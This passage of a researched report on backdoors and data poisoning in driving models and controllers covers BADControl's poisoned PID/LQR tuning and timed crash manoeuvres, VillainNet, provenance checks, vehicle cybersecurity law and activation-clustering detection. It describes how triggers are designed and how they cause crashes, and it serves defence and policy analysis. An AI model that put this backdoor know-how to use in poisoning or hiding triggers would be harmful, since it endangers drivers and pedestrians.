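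Wang and colleagues also claim that the backdoor improved the model's ordinary answers. Some measures of how closely the answers matched reference texts rose, but two others, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, were lower than for the clean model. The researchers didn't test any defences. They also scored only text, so the results don't show whether a false answer would have changed the car's path.

### A controller that overreacts to one rhythm

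Engineers may use recorded driving data to choose the numbers in the feedback formulas used for control, so an attacker who poisons that data can corrupt the formulas too. *BADControl*, a paper by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, showed how this could plant a backdoor in a controller with only three adjustable numbers.

The most common such formula is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. In adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, it calculates

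$$u_k = K_p\,e_k + K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\,T_s + K_d\,\frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}.$$

Here $u_k$ is the command to accelerate or brake at step $k$, the error $e_k$ is the difference between the measured distance and the desired one, and $T_s$ is the time between steps. The first term responds to the current error, the second to errors that have built up, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The data determines the gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, which set the strength of each response.

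A controller with badly chosen gains can overreact when a disturbance repeats at a particular frequency, much as a swing goes higher when someone pushes it in time. Burbano and colleagues looked for small changes to the data that would make the controller amplify disturbances at one frequency as much as possible. The changed controller still had to be stable, because engineers would reject one that lost control in ordinary use.

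The changes could be small enough to pass easily for sensor noise. For one lane-keeping controller, the researchers altered 10% of the data points by no more than 0.1% of the largest recorded value. The controller then amplified its most sensitive frequency 2.5 times, whereas the clean one didn't amplify any frequency.

To cause a crash, the attacker drives ahead of an ordinary car that the victim is following, and repeatedly speeds up and slows down at the chosen frequency. The ordinary car's cruise control copies this motion. The victim's controller amplifies it until the victim is accelerating while the ordinary car is braking, and the two collide without involving the attacker's car.

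The researchers simulated this at 72 to 104 km/h with gaps of 15 or 20 metres. They also tested a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), another standard controller, which here used the cars' relative speed as well as the distance between them.

| Strongest acceleration or braking by the attacker | Crashes with backdoored PID (%) | Crashes with backdoored LQR (%) | Crashes with clean controllers (%) |
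|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–3 m/s² | 33 | 78 | 0 |
| 3.5–5 m/s² | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The paper's 100% crash rate therefore applies only to harder driving. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop a car at 72 km/h in four seconds, so other drivers might well notice repeated braking this hard. But moderate random errors in the manoeuvre did not reduce the number of crashes, so the attacker didn't need perfect timing.

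For lane keeping, the attacker places patches along the road at regular intervals, so that the car's estimate of its position swings from side to side as it drives over them. The car crossed the lane line by up to 62% of its own width (about 1.3 metres) with the backdoored PID controller and 43% (about 0.9 metres) with the backdoored LQR controller. The clean car did not cross the line, because the researchers had chosen a disturbance just strong enough to bring it there.

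The attack also worked on two small robots travelling at 1 metre per second. The follower hit the leader in half the tests when the leader varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, and in all of them when it varied by 0.5 or more. A follower with a clean controller never hit the leader.

Acero, a tool that searches for manoeuvres that cause crashes, found only one crash in 30 runs with the backdoored PID controller and none in 30 with LQR. At each step, Acero chooses the action that brings the cars closest to a collision. The attacker's manoeuvre sometimes has to move them away from a collision first, so Acero was unlikely to find it.

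White-box testing should be much more effective here than on a neural network. An engineer who has the gains and a model of how the car moves can calculate how strongly the controller amplifies each frequency, and an unusual peak would be easy to spot. A tester who could only drive the car would have to try the right frequency to find it.

### Two ways to limit the overreaction

Burbano and colleagues proposed two defences, both applied when engineers choose the gains. The simpler one, regularisation, adds a penalty for large values to the tuning calculation. They tried a range of penalties and reported the lowest amplification they achieved. The table converts their figures from decibels into multiples.

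| Backdoored controller | Greatest amplification without a penalty | Greatest amplification with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PID, cruise control | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| PID, lane keeping | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| LQR, cruise control | 5.2 times | 5.2 times |
| LQR, lane keeping | 1.9 times | 1.0 times |

The penalty did not help LQR cruise control, the most sensitive of the four. In a PID controller the penalty applies directly to the gains, but in LQR it applies to intermediate values, and the tuning calculation can still produce a controller with a sharp peak.

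The penalty also weakens the controller's response. As the penalty on a PID controller grows, all three gains approach zero, and a controller with gains of zero would never brake. A moderate penalty could make the car slower to correct its distance or its position in the lane. The researchers did not measure this effect, so their results don't show how much safety in ordinary driving an engineer would give up for protection against poisoning.

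The other defence, robust optimisation, was designed for LQR. It chooses the controller $K$ that performs best on the collected data, but accepts only controllers that would stay below a set amplification $\gamma$ whatever the attacker had done to that data, within a limit:

$$\min_K \; L(K) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|G_K\|_\infty < \gamma \;\text{ for every change } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\|_{\max} \le \varepsilon.$$

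$L(K)$ measures how poorly the controller performs, $\|G_K\|_\infty$ is its greatest amplification at any frequency, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to any single data point. The researchers used a theorem from control theory to replace checking infinitely many possible changes with one condition that a computer can solve. In the cruise-control example they plotted, the protected controller responded almost exactly like a clean one, and they report that in several simulations the attacker could not cause a crash.

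The guarantee covers only changes smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the engineer must choose that limit without knowing what an attacker did. A larger change could still plant a backdoor if the limit is too small. Setting it too high forces the calculation to allow for cars that behave very differently from the real one, which could produce an overcautious controller or leave no controller that meets the condition. Burbano and colleagues did not measure how the choice affects braking, following distance or comfort.

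## Has such an attack happened on the road, and would it cause a crash?

A single news search in late October 2026 found no confirmed case of a poisoned or backdoored driving model on public roads. All ten results were research reports or coverage of them. One, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026), concerned a laboratory backdoor in robots. The search did not cover incident databases or regulators' crash files, which could contain a case that no journalist reported.

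Whether such an attack would cause a crash is a separate question, because a car has several chances to correct a model's mistake.

### The 494 incidents of 2025

Most of the car-hacking incidents reported in 2025 involved data breaches or ransomware, so their number doesn't show that attacks on learned components are common. Upstream Security, which sells cybersecurity products to the car industry, counted 494 publicly reported cyber incidents in the automotive and mobility sector that year, nearly twice as many as in 2024. According to Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026), 44% of them (about 217) were ransomware attacks and 68% (about 336) involved data breaches, with some incidents counted as both. Attackers worked remotely in 92% of cases, and the most exposed systems were company servers and the interfaces that connect them to cars and apps.

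A gang can hack a carmaker and lock its files without changing what any neural network has learned. Upstream names training-data poisoning as a risk, but Techtime gives no example of it. Upstream also has a commercial interest in a high count, and better reporting could explain part of the increase. The breaches still matter for poisoning because an intruder who can copy data from a company's servers may also be able to alter it.

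### Why investigators could miss an attack

Learned components make mistakes without any attacker. Even the clean agent in Chen and colleagues' simulator tests failed on some routes. An investigator who found that a car had misread a lane could therefore attribute it to ordinary error. If the trigger was another car's manoeuvre or a patch of mud, it might also be gone. To look further, the investigator would need the weights and training data, which the manufacturer holds. A backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared causes no incident to investigate.

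How much the lack of confirmed cases tells us depends on how often investigators would recognise an attack. If they recognise each one with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ attacks all escape notice is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ were 5%, there would be a 77% chance that five attacks would all escape notice, but only a 0.6% chance that 100 would. The lack of known cases would therefore be good evidence against frequent attacks, but not against a handful. Nobody has measured $q$, and a manufacturer that recognised an attack might not disclose it.

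### From a wrong output to a collision

Suppose a backdoored detector fails to report a stopped car ahead. The vehicle may still avoid it.

Tracking software combines detections from several frames, so one missed detection doesn't make an object disappear. This works well against random errors: a detector with an independent 10% chance of missing a car in each frame would miss it five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. But a backdoor's errors are not independent. If the trigger is a sticker that stays in view, a detector that misses the car in one frame will probably miss it in the next, and the tracker will eventually drop it. A trigger that works only at close range, like the small patches of mud in the DBALD tests, gives the tracker more correct detections before the errors begin.

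The distance at which the error ends also matters. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 50 km/h, with firm braking of 7 m/s², that is about 14 metres. If the detector recovers when the stopped car is 30 metres away, the vehicle has 16 metres, or just over a second, in which to react. If it recovers at 10 metres, the vehicle will hit the car at about 26 km/h even if it brakes instantly.

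Another sensor may detect what the first one missed, unless the attacker has also poisoned the network that combines their data. In the MOBA tests, adding a camera helped against attacks that made vehicles disappear from detection, but not against attacks that shrank their bounding boxes.

Rule-based emergency braking estimates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the gap is closing, and it brakes if that time falls below a set limit. For example, a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second leaves two seconds. The rule helps if the distance comes straight from radar or lidar. If the distance comes from the poisoned detector's list of objects, the rule can't respond to a car that the detector left off the list. Emergency braking also can't stop a car from steering off an empty road, and a false obstacle could make the car brake suddenly in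 front of other traffic.

Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink*, argues that these safeguards limit attacks on road signs, because a car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. He is more worried by an experiment at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which a sign reading "Proceed" directed a vision-language driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The attack used an adversarial input, not poisoning. The result suggests that a safeguard is less useful if the model it is meant to check can override it, but the researchers used simulations and a miniature car, so they didn't show that a sign could override a production car's emergency brakes.

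Finally, a safety driver can take over, though driverless taxis don't have one. The driver needs time to notice the problem, and one who takes 1.5 seconds to respond at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. A response that fast may be soon enough to correct a slow drift across the lane but too late for a sudden turn.

### How often researchers have tested the whole chain

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for experiments that ran a complete driving system and reported what the vehicle did. Their search covered January 2017 to January 2024 and began with 9,748 papers. They read 50 in full and kept 21. They rejected papers that tested a model only on recorded data, including some whose "real-world" test used a camera on a human-driven car.

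The 21 papers are not a measure of how much attack research tests the whole chain, because the researchers rejected some of the others for different reasons, such as attacking a sensor and not a neural network. But they show how little of the whole-system evidence concerns poisoning:

| Feature of the experiment | All attacks | Poisoning attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the taxonomy | 21 | 2 |
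| Included a real car | 2 | 0 |
| Target system combined several types of sensor | 10 | 0 |
| Attacker had access to the model's internals in at least one version | 18 | 2 |

In both papers on real cars, the researchers tested adversarial inputs on Teslas. One team put markings on the road that the car mistook for a lane line, and the other projected images of people and signs.

In the older poisoning paper, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) used a mark on a billboard as the trigger. The car, in a simulator made by the online school Udacity, veered off the road to the right. In the other, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) poisoned a controller for congested traffic and tested it in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Their trigger was a combination of speeds and positions that the attacker created by driving in front of the victim. The victim's car then hit the car ahead.

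In a third paper, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2021) altered a driving agent's weights directly, and also its input images, and the simulated car left its lane and ignored traffic lights. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues label this an attack on the input in their table but also list it among attacks at training time. Counting it as poisoning would raise the total to three papers, none of which used a real car.

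The taxonomy's search ended before several closed-loop tests of poisoned models appeared, including the lane-following robot that drove past mud stickers, the MetaDrive agents and BADControl. The search also excluded multimedia conferences, which may be why the taxonomy omits Han and colleagues' test, in which a ground vehicle drove into trees. These tests add to the evidence that poisoning can change how a vehicle moves, but they all used simulators or small robots.

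In an experiment with adversarial inputs, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that existing attacks could make a detector miss stop signs or pedestrians without making the car do anything dangerous. The attacks' designers had largely ignored physical details such as how hard the car could brake, how fast it could steer and where its cameras were. When the team took these into account, their attack's success rate rose by about 70%. Success on images can therefore exaggerate the danger from an attacker who ignores these details, but one who understands the car may be able to cause dangerous driving much more often. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found little research into why some model errors never affect the vehicle.

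### VillainNet and the hostage taxi

Press coverage often skips the steps between a model error and a crash. VillainNet is a backdoor for supernets, networks that contain many smaller subnetworks and switch between them as conditions change. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* says VillainNet gives attackers control of the vehicle, and that they could hold a taxi's passengers hostage by threatening to crash it. El Periódico's *Un “punto ciego” de la IA podría permitir a ciberdelincuentes secuestrar vehículos* (2026) says attackers might also control vehicles remotely and change their destinations.

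*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, without using a car or a driving simulator. A backdoor that mislabels a sign doesn't let anyone steer the car or send it commands. To threaten passengers, the attacker would need the false label to get past the map, the planner and the brakes, and would have to control when that happened.

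In the experiments, a coloured square in the image triggered the attack, and it did so reliably only when the subnetwork the researchers had chosen was running. Georgia Tech suggests that rain could trigger the attack, but rain would matter only if the car's software switched to that subnetwork in wet weather, and the square would still have to be in view.

Success rates for traffic signs ranged from 75.0% to 99.6%, depending on the supernet and the subnetwork attacked, so the advertised 99% is also near the top of the range. The claim that VillainNet can affect "any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI" is even less justified. The researchers tested two supernets, and a car that uses one fixed network has no subnetworks in which to hide this backdoor, although it could contain an ordinary one. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge "a practical gap" between their work and real-world attacks,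 and they tested no production system. Their results support a warning about supernets, but the hostage scenario is speculation.

### Is the danger overstated or understated?

Sceptics can object that the experiments rely on simulators, small models and attackers with generous access. The objection about simulators is strong, because neither the taxonomy nor the later closed-loop tests include a poisoned model driving a full-size car through traffic with its other safeguards working. Physical conditions can also weaken an attack, as Liao and colleagues found when they added rain and blur to photographs of real cones.

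It is less clear that small experiments exaggerate the threat. An attacker could hardly poison 15% of a large fleet's recordings, as MOBA did with a small dataset, but might not need to poison such a large share if Souly and colleagues' result for language models also holds for driving models.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out because the attacker must reach the dataset before training. This is reasonable for an outsider trying to break into a carmaker, but less convincing for web images, some of which an attacker could replace by buying an expired domain, or for the software packages that criminals have already compromised. An attacker who needs the model's internals could study an openly available model, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, if the target company builds on it. Still, no public account of these compromises describes an attacker reaching a driving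 company's training data, so the sceptics are right that the complete attack route remains unproven.

The main reason to think the danger is understated is that an attacker chooses the moment. The chance of a crash during a given stretch of driving is roughly

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{error}),$$

where the last term is the chance that an error leads to a crash. Most random errors happen when nothing is close enough to hit. If only one in 1,000 happens in a dangerous place, the last term is at most 0.001. An attacker can wait for the dangerous place and make that term far larger. The experiments support this argument, at least in simulation. BADControl's timed manoeuvre caused crashes that an automated search almost never found, and Wang and Luo's team did better once they planned around the car's physical limits. A long record of safe driving is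 therefore weak evidence about a backdoor, because it may not include a single mile with the trigger present.

The other argument is that thousands of cars may run the same model, so a single successful poisoning would affect them all. How many would crash depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a sticker, someone has to put one up at every site. Rain could activate the backdoor in many cars at once, but the cars would also encounter rain during testing, which could expose the backdoor. To cause crashes across a fleet, an attacker would need a trigger that was rare during development and common afterwards, which is much harder to arrange than a sticker on one sign. The company could also withdraw the model from every car after the first few crashes, if someone recognised their common cause.

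## Which checks of origin keep tampered code and data out, and what does the law require?

Developers can block some attacks by checking where each recording, package and model file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. These checks work well against an attacker who alters a file on its way to the developer or the car. They don't help if the file was already bad when its source approved it, and poisoning often happens before then. UN rules require carmakers to protect software updates and manage risks from suppliers, but the main cybersecurity rule doesn't mention training data.

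### One clip on its way to the training server

Suppose a fleet car records a 20-second clip as it approaches a parked van with a small round sticker on its back door. An attacker who wants the perception network to fail to detect vehicles with that sticker needs the clip to enter training without the box that marks the van.

The car's data logger can protect the clip by calculating its hash and signing it. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The logger signs the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature:

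$$h = H(\text{clip}), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_{\text{private}}(h), \qquad \text{Verify}_{\text{public}}(h, s) = \text{true}.$$

If an intruder at the data centre later swaps in an altered clip, its hash won't match and the developer can reject it. But an intruder in the logger can alter the clip before the logger signs it, and the signature will then be valid. Keeping the private key in a separate security chip stops the intruder from copying the key, but not from giving the chip an altered clip to sign. Someone who puts the sticker on a real van doesn't need to break into anything, because the recording is genuine.

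The developer then blurs faces, compresses the video and cuts it to length. Each step changes the file, so the logger's hash no longer matches. To keep the chain unbroken, the developer needs a signed record of every step, with the hash of the file before and after and the version of the program that changed it. An attacker could alter the clip unnoticed at any step that lacks a record.

Next, the clip goes to a labelling firm, where a dishonest employee deletes the box marking the van. The firm signs the labels it returns, and the signature is still valid because the labels came from the firm. If a reviewer notices the missing box, the developer can use the signature to trace the labels to the firm and recheck its other work.

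Before training, the developer lists every example in a manifest. If $h_i$ is the hash of clip $i$ together with its labels, the developer can protect the whole dataset with one more hash:

$$R = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_n),$$

where $\|$ means joining the hashes end to end. For 10 million clips, the list takes up 320 MB, but $R$ is still only 32 bytes. Changing, adding or removing a single clip changes $R$. The developer signs $R$, and the training program recalculates it before it starts. A developer that stores its own copies shouldn't get the false alarms that resized images cause in web datasets.

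The manifest would show if anyone deleted the van's box after the developer signed $R$, but it can't reveal the employee's earlier deletion because $R$ already includes the altered labels.

### Packages, builds and the training run

Developers can protect the training code in a similar way by pinning packages, which means listing the exact version and hash of each package the installer may accept. Pinning the hash would have blocked the fake torchtriton, because the outsider's file differed from PyTorch's. It would also have kept a team on an older version of LiteLLM when attackers released the malicious ones.

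Developers eventually have to update their pinned versions, though, and a developer who pins a malicious version will keep installing it. Waiting a week before adopting a new release would have avoided several of the attacks described earlier, which users or maintainers discovered within hours or days. But waiting also delays security fixes by a week, unless the developer makes exceptions for them.

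Isolated builds address attacks on the build process. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of protection for builds. The highest level in its first full version requires the build service to prevent one build from influencing another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the code it is building. The Ultralytics attackers got their code into a build through a shared cache, which is the kind of influence this level is meant to prevent. Their first malicious releases had genuine signed build records, so a developer who checked only that a record existed would have accepted them.

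With ordinary software, a second team can sometimes compile the same source code and compare hashes. Training is harder to check this way because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The rounding differences grow over many training steps, so two runs without tampering usually produce different weights. Developers can force a fixed order, but this often slows training somewhat. Compilation is easier to repeat, and comparing the output of two separate installations could expose a compiler altered on one machine, but not an alteration shared by both copies.

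A blind backdoor, which comes from altered training code, would pass the manifest check because the stored clips don't change. To catch it, the developer would have to compare the hash of the training code with the hash of a reviewed version. The comparison would still miss the backdoor if the reviewed version already contained the altered loss calculation and the reviewer hadn't noticed it.

### Model files, signatures and bills of materials

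After training, the developer can save the weights in a safetensors file. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The weights follow as plain numbers. Loading the file only requires copying these numbers into memory, so it can't call a function, whereas loading a pickle file can. A team that converts an old pickle file to this format still has to open it once, and should do so on an isolated computer. A safetensors file would still preserve a backdoor learned from the altered clip, because the backdoor is part of the weights.

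A model signature shows whether anyone has changed the file since a particular person or organisation signed it. Google (2025), working with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a signing tool through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The tool hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes. Developers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or with Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

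Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a user who checks one of these signatures must specify whose identity they expect. Otherwise, a malicious model that an attacker signed under their own name could pass. An attacker who takes over the real developer's account, as happened with LiteLLM, might be able to produce a signature that passes even this check.

Google describes the purpose of model signing as verifying that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. If they trained that model on the altered clip, it has the backdoor and its signature is still correct. OpenSSF points out that model repositories don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. If the training system signs the weights as soon as it finishes, there is little opportunity to swap them, but an employee who signs them a week later might sign a replacement.

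Large publishers began signing models in 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March of that year. The tool's developers then turned its format into a specification, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced in June. OpenSSF lists Google's Kaggle among the repositories with built-in signing. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (March 2026) still listed further standardisation as a future direction.

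Most of these announcements come from organisations that built the tools. They show that a large publisher can sign its models routinely, but they are weak evidence of how many carmakers check a signature before loading a file. NVIDIA's commitment covers NGC, so a carmaker that downloads one of its driving models from another site should find out whether that copy is signed.

A bill of materials is a list of what a product contains. For software, these lists traditionally named packages, but two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now include models and datasets. If someone discovers that a public dataset was poisoned, a carmaker with complete lists can quickly find every network trained on that dataset, including those the carmaker fine-tuned from a supplier's model. The names have to be exact, as the confusion between "pytorch-lightning" and "lightning" showed.

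A bill of materials doesn't reveal poisoning, and it may list items that the carmaker can't examine, such as the proprietary driving data behind NVIDIA's Alpamayo.

### Updates to the car

The finished network reaches the car as a software update. Uptane, an open standard for securing car updates, divides the authority to approve them between two sources because its designers assumed that attackers would eventually break into one of the carmaker's servers.

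One design for securing car software updates relies on two sources. The first is the image repository, where staff sign every update with keys they keep offline. The second is the director, an online server that signs instructions about which updates a particular car should install. The car's main update computer installs a file only if both sources list it with the same hash, so an intruder who controls the director can choose only among updates that staff have already signed. Some small controllers check just the director's signature because they have little computing power, but a computer that can run neural networks should be able to do the full check.

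The intruder could still try to send an old update with a known flaw. Uptane prevents this by having the car refuse any update with a lower version number than the one it has. This rollback protection would stop an attacker from reinstalling a backdoored network after the developer had replaced it. But a developer who discovers a backdoor in the newest network also can't just send out the previous one again, and has to sign the older weights as a new release with a higher number.

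None of this would stop the clip with the missing box. The backdoored network would have valid signatures and the right version number, and the update system would deliver it securely to every car.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

The main international cybersecurity rule for cars is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), written by a forum that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts. The EU and Japan apply it, but the US doesn't belong to the 1958 agreement under which it was made.

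A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the way it manages cybersecurity from development until the last vehicles leave the road. It then needs approval for each vehicle type, for which it must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" and manage supplier-related risks. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that manufacturers must pass security requirements on to their suppliers. A labelling firm would therefore have duties only under its contract with the manufacturer.

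The regulation's list of threats includes neither training data nor machine learning, though some entries come close:

| Threat in Regulation 155 | Possible application to learned software |
|---|---|
| Staff abuse their access to back-end servers | An insider alters stored clips or weights |
| Someone falsifies a vehicle's driving data, such as its speed or direction | An intruder in a logger alters records that serve as training labels |
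| Someone manipulates software before an intact update process | The update system delivers a backdoored network |
| A supplier's hardware or software enables an attack | A pretrained model contains a backdoor |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and an approval authority might read the list more narrowly. For example, the entry on servers covers those related to vehicles already on the road, which may not include a separate training cluster. But manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and it would be hard to argue that this excludes poisoning when a car drives with neural networks.

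The mitigations are less convincing. UNECE prescribes secure update procedures for software manipulated before the update, but these would still deliver the altered software. It requires manufacturers to follow "cybersecurity best practices" for compromised supplies, but does not specify what those are for a dataset or a set of weights. For falsified driving data, it suggests comparing data from different sources, which might catch a false speed record but not a missing box.

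UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to protect software updates from manipulation before the update process begins, and to have suitable ways to verify the software's functions and code. They must also keep a register of the software versions relevant to a vehicle's approval, with data such as hashes for checking that nobody has changed them. If an update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

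A manufacturer could meet the duty to keep hashes by hashing the finished weights. The hash would expose any later change to the weights but not a change to the training data, because it describes only the version that the manufacturer released.

Recent proposals to amend the two regulations mostly concern other matters. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks draft vehicle rules, lists proposals on software numbering, vehicles built in stages by several companies, and which national authority should issue certificates. Germany raised the last issue after one authority certified a manufacturer's security management and another approved its vehicle, which made enforcement difficult. China has called for a separate regulation on vehicle data security and offered to propose specific requirements by February 2028.

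### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, UNECE's forum approved international rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. This approval doesn't yet make them binding. The rules take the form of both a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which countries would recognise one another's approvals.

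Regulation 185 was still a draft in late 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. It therefore can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a car-security company, an automated system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must support this claim with simulations, tests on tracks and public roads, and technical assessments. These tests can show how well a car handles ordinary driving and many emergencies, but a backdoor with an unusual trigger could stay hidden through all of them. An assessor could ask for evidence of where the training data came from as part of the safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough, but the summary doesn't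 mention such a requirement. For cybersecurity, it refers to Regulations 155 and 156.

Proposed guidance on incident reports would probably require a manufacturer to report a backdoor found before it caused any harm. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a change from reporting compromised safety-relevant control units to reporting any cybersecurity threat to them.

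China has chosen its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for vehicles that drive themselves under at least some conditions. It takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act deals with poisoning most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or a pretrained component (model poisoning).

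But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the AI in type-approved cars. In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 2 exempts high-risk AI from most of the Act if it is in products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle approval. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A duty to guard against data poisoning would apply to carmakers only if the Commission put one into those rules, and it would have some freedom over how strict to make that duty.

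The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap. It requires manufacturers of many digital products to draw up a software bill of materials, but lawmakers excluded products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation to avoid regulating cars twice. As a result, carmakers follow the more general wording of Regulation 155 instead of the more specific duties on poisoning and bills of materials that apply to other products.

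### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The US has instead banned certain suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) prohibits the import or sale of connected vehicles whose automated-driving or communication software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, argues that both governments can compel companies to cooperate with their intelligence services, which could then collect data from American cars or control them remotely.

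The software ban begins with model year 2027. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that the ban exempts software components finished before 17 March 2026, provided no Chinese or Russian entity maintains or alters them afterwards. A neural network that a Chinese supplier trained before that date could presumably stay in new cars. For later software, manufacturers must declare that they have checked their suppliers and found no prohibited link, and must keep the evidence. The Bureau can also authorise exceptions.

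Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns* notes that the rule explicitly covers application, middleware and system software. The rule excludes open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own products without sharing the changes. The ban might therefore not apply to a carmaker that used Baidu's Apollo unaltered, but it would apply to one that adapted Apollo for its own cars and kept the changes private. It is unclear how the rule would treat a Chinese labelling firm, which helps develop a network but supplies no software that runs in the car.

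The ban could keep out a backdoor that a Chinese or Russian supplier planted under government pressure. It wouldn't have stopped the LiteLLM attackers, who broke into someone else's package. It could also exclude software that nobody has tampered with, since the rule depends on who made the software and doesn't require inspecting the weights.

The original proposal would have required manufacturers to submit a bill of materials for their software or hardware. In the final version, the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed what it collects, so the government won't automatically have a list to search when someone discovers a compromised component.

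### Industry standards and the missing backdoor test

Two industry standards give engineers more detail, though neither is law in itself. The first, ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Engineers list what they need to protect, work out how someone could attack it, rate the likely harm and the difficulty of the attack, and decide what to do. Customers and suppliers must also agree on who is responsible for which security tasks. The standard has no separate clause on machine learning, so a carmaker could overlook training data and weights, but it can apply the method to them by listing them among the things to protect.

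ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. Under it, developers should set requirements for each dataset, check that the finished data meets them, and analyse how faults in the data could make the vehicle unsafe. This work might uncover the van's missing box, because a wrong label is a fault whether or not someone intended it. But the standard concentrates on errors and shortcomings in AI systems, and an attacker can choose examples that pass a quality check. Clean-label poisoning would be particularly hard to find this way.

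Regulations 155 and 156, the AI Act and the US rule don't specifically require a manufacturer to test a trained network for backdoors. Regulation 155 comes closest, because manufacturers must test whether their security measures work, and the approval authority must test a sample of those measures on a vehicle. But the authority's tests concentrate on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated as high, so a manufacturer may have to show that its defences against poisoning work if it rated poisoning as a high risk. If it left poisoning out, it may never have to do so, unless the authority decides that the assessment is incomplete and refuses approval.

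## Can poisoned examples be filtered out or made harmless in training?

A clip can pass every check of where it came from and still be poisoned, like the one of the van with the missing box. The developer can try to find and remove such clips, or train in a way that limits how much a few of them can affect the model. Filters have removed almost all the poisoned examples in some experiments on small images and almost none in others.

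### Two groups under one label

A BadNet labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of what is printed on it, and a stop sign with a yellow square "speed limit" because of the square. This difference often appears in the network's features, the numbers that its later layers use to summarise an image. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used it to find poisoned examples:

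1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the features from the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label and compress each one's features to about ten numbers.
4. Split each label's examples into two clusters, so that each example is in the cluster whose average is closer.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

Step 4 always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the result depends on step 5. The most reliable test was to train a new network without one cluster and see how it labelled the examples left out. It usually gave genuine examples their existing label and poisoned ones the label they had before the attack. Comparing the clusters' sizes takes less computation but is less reliable. One clean class of digits split 70/30, almost the same split as in a class of warning signs with 30% of its examples poisoned.

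On traffic signs cropped from dashcam video, activation clustering found every poisoned sign without a false alarm. However, the researchers poisoned 15% or 33% of the class in these tests. They couldn't install a backdoor in the sign network by poisoning 10% or less, so they couldn't test the method on the small shares that a careful attacker would prefer.

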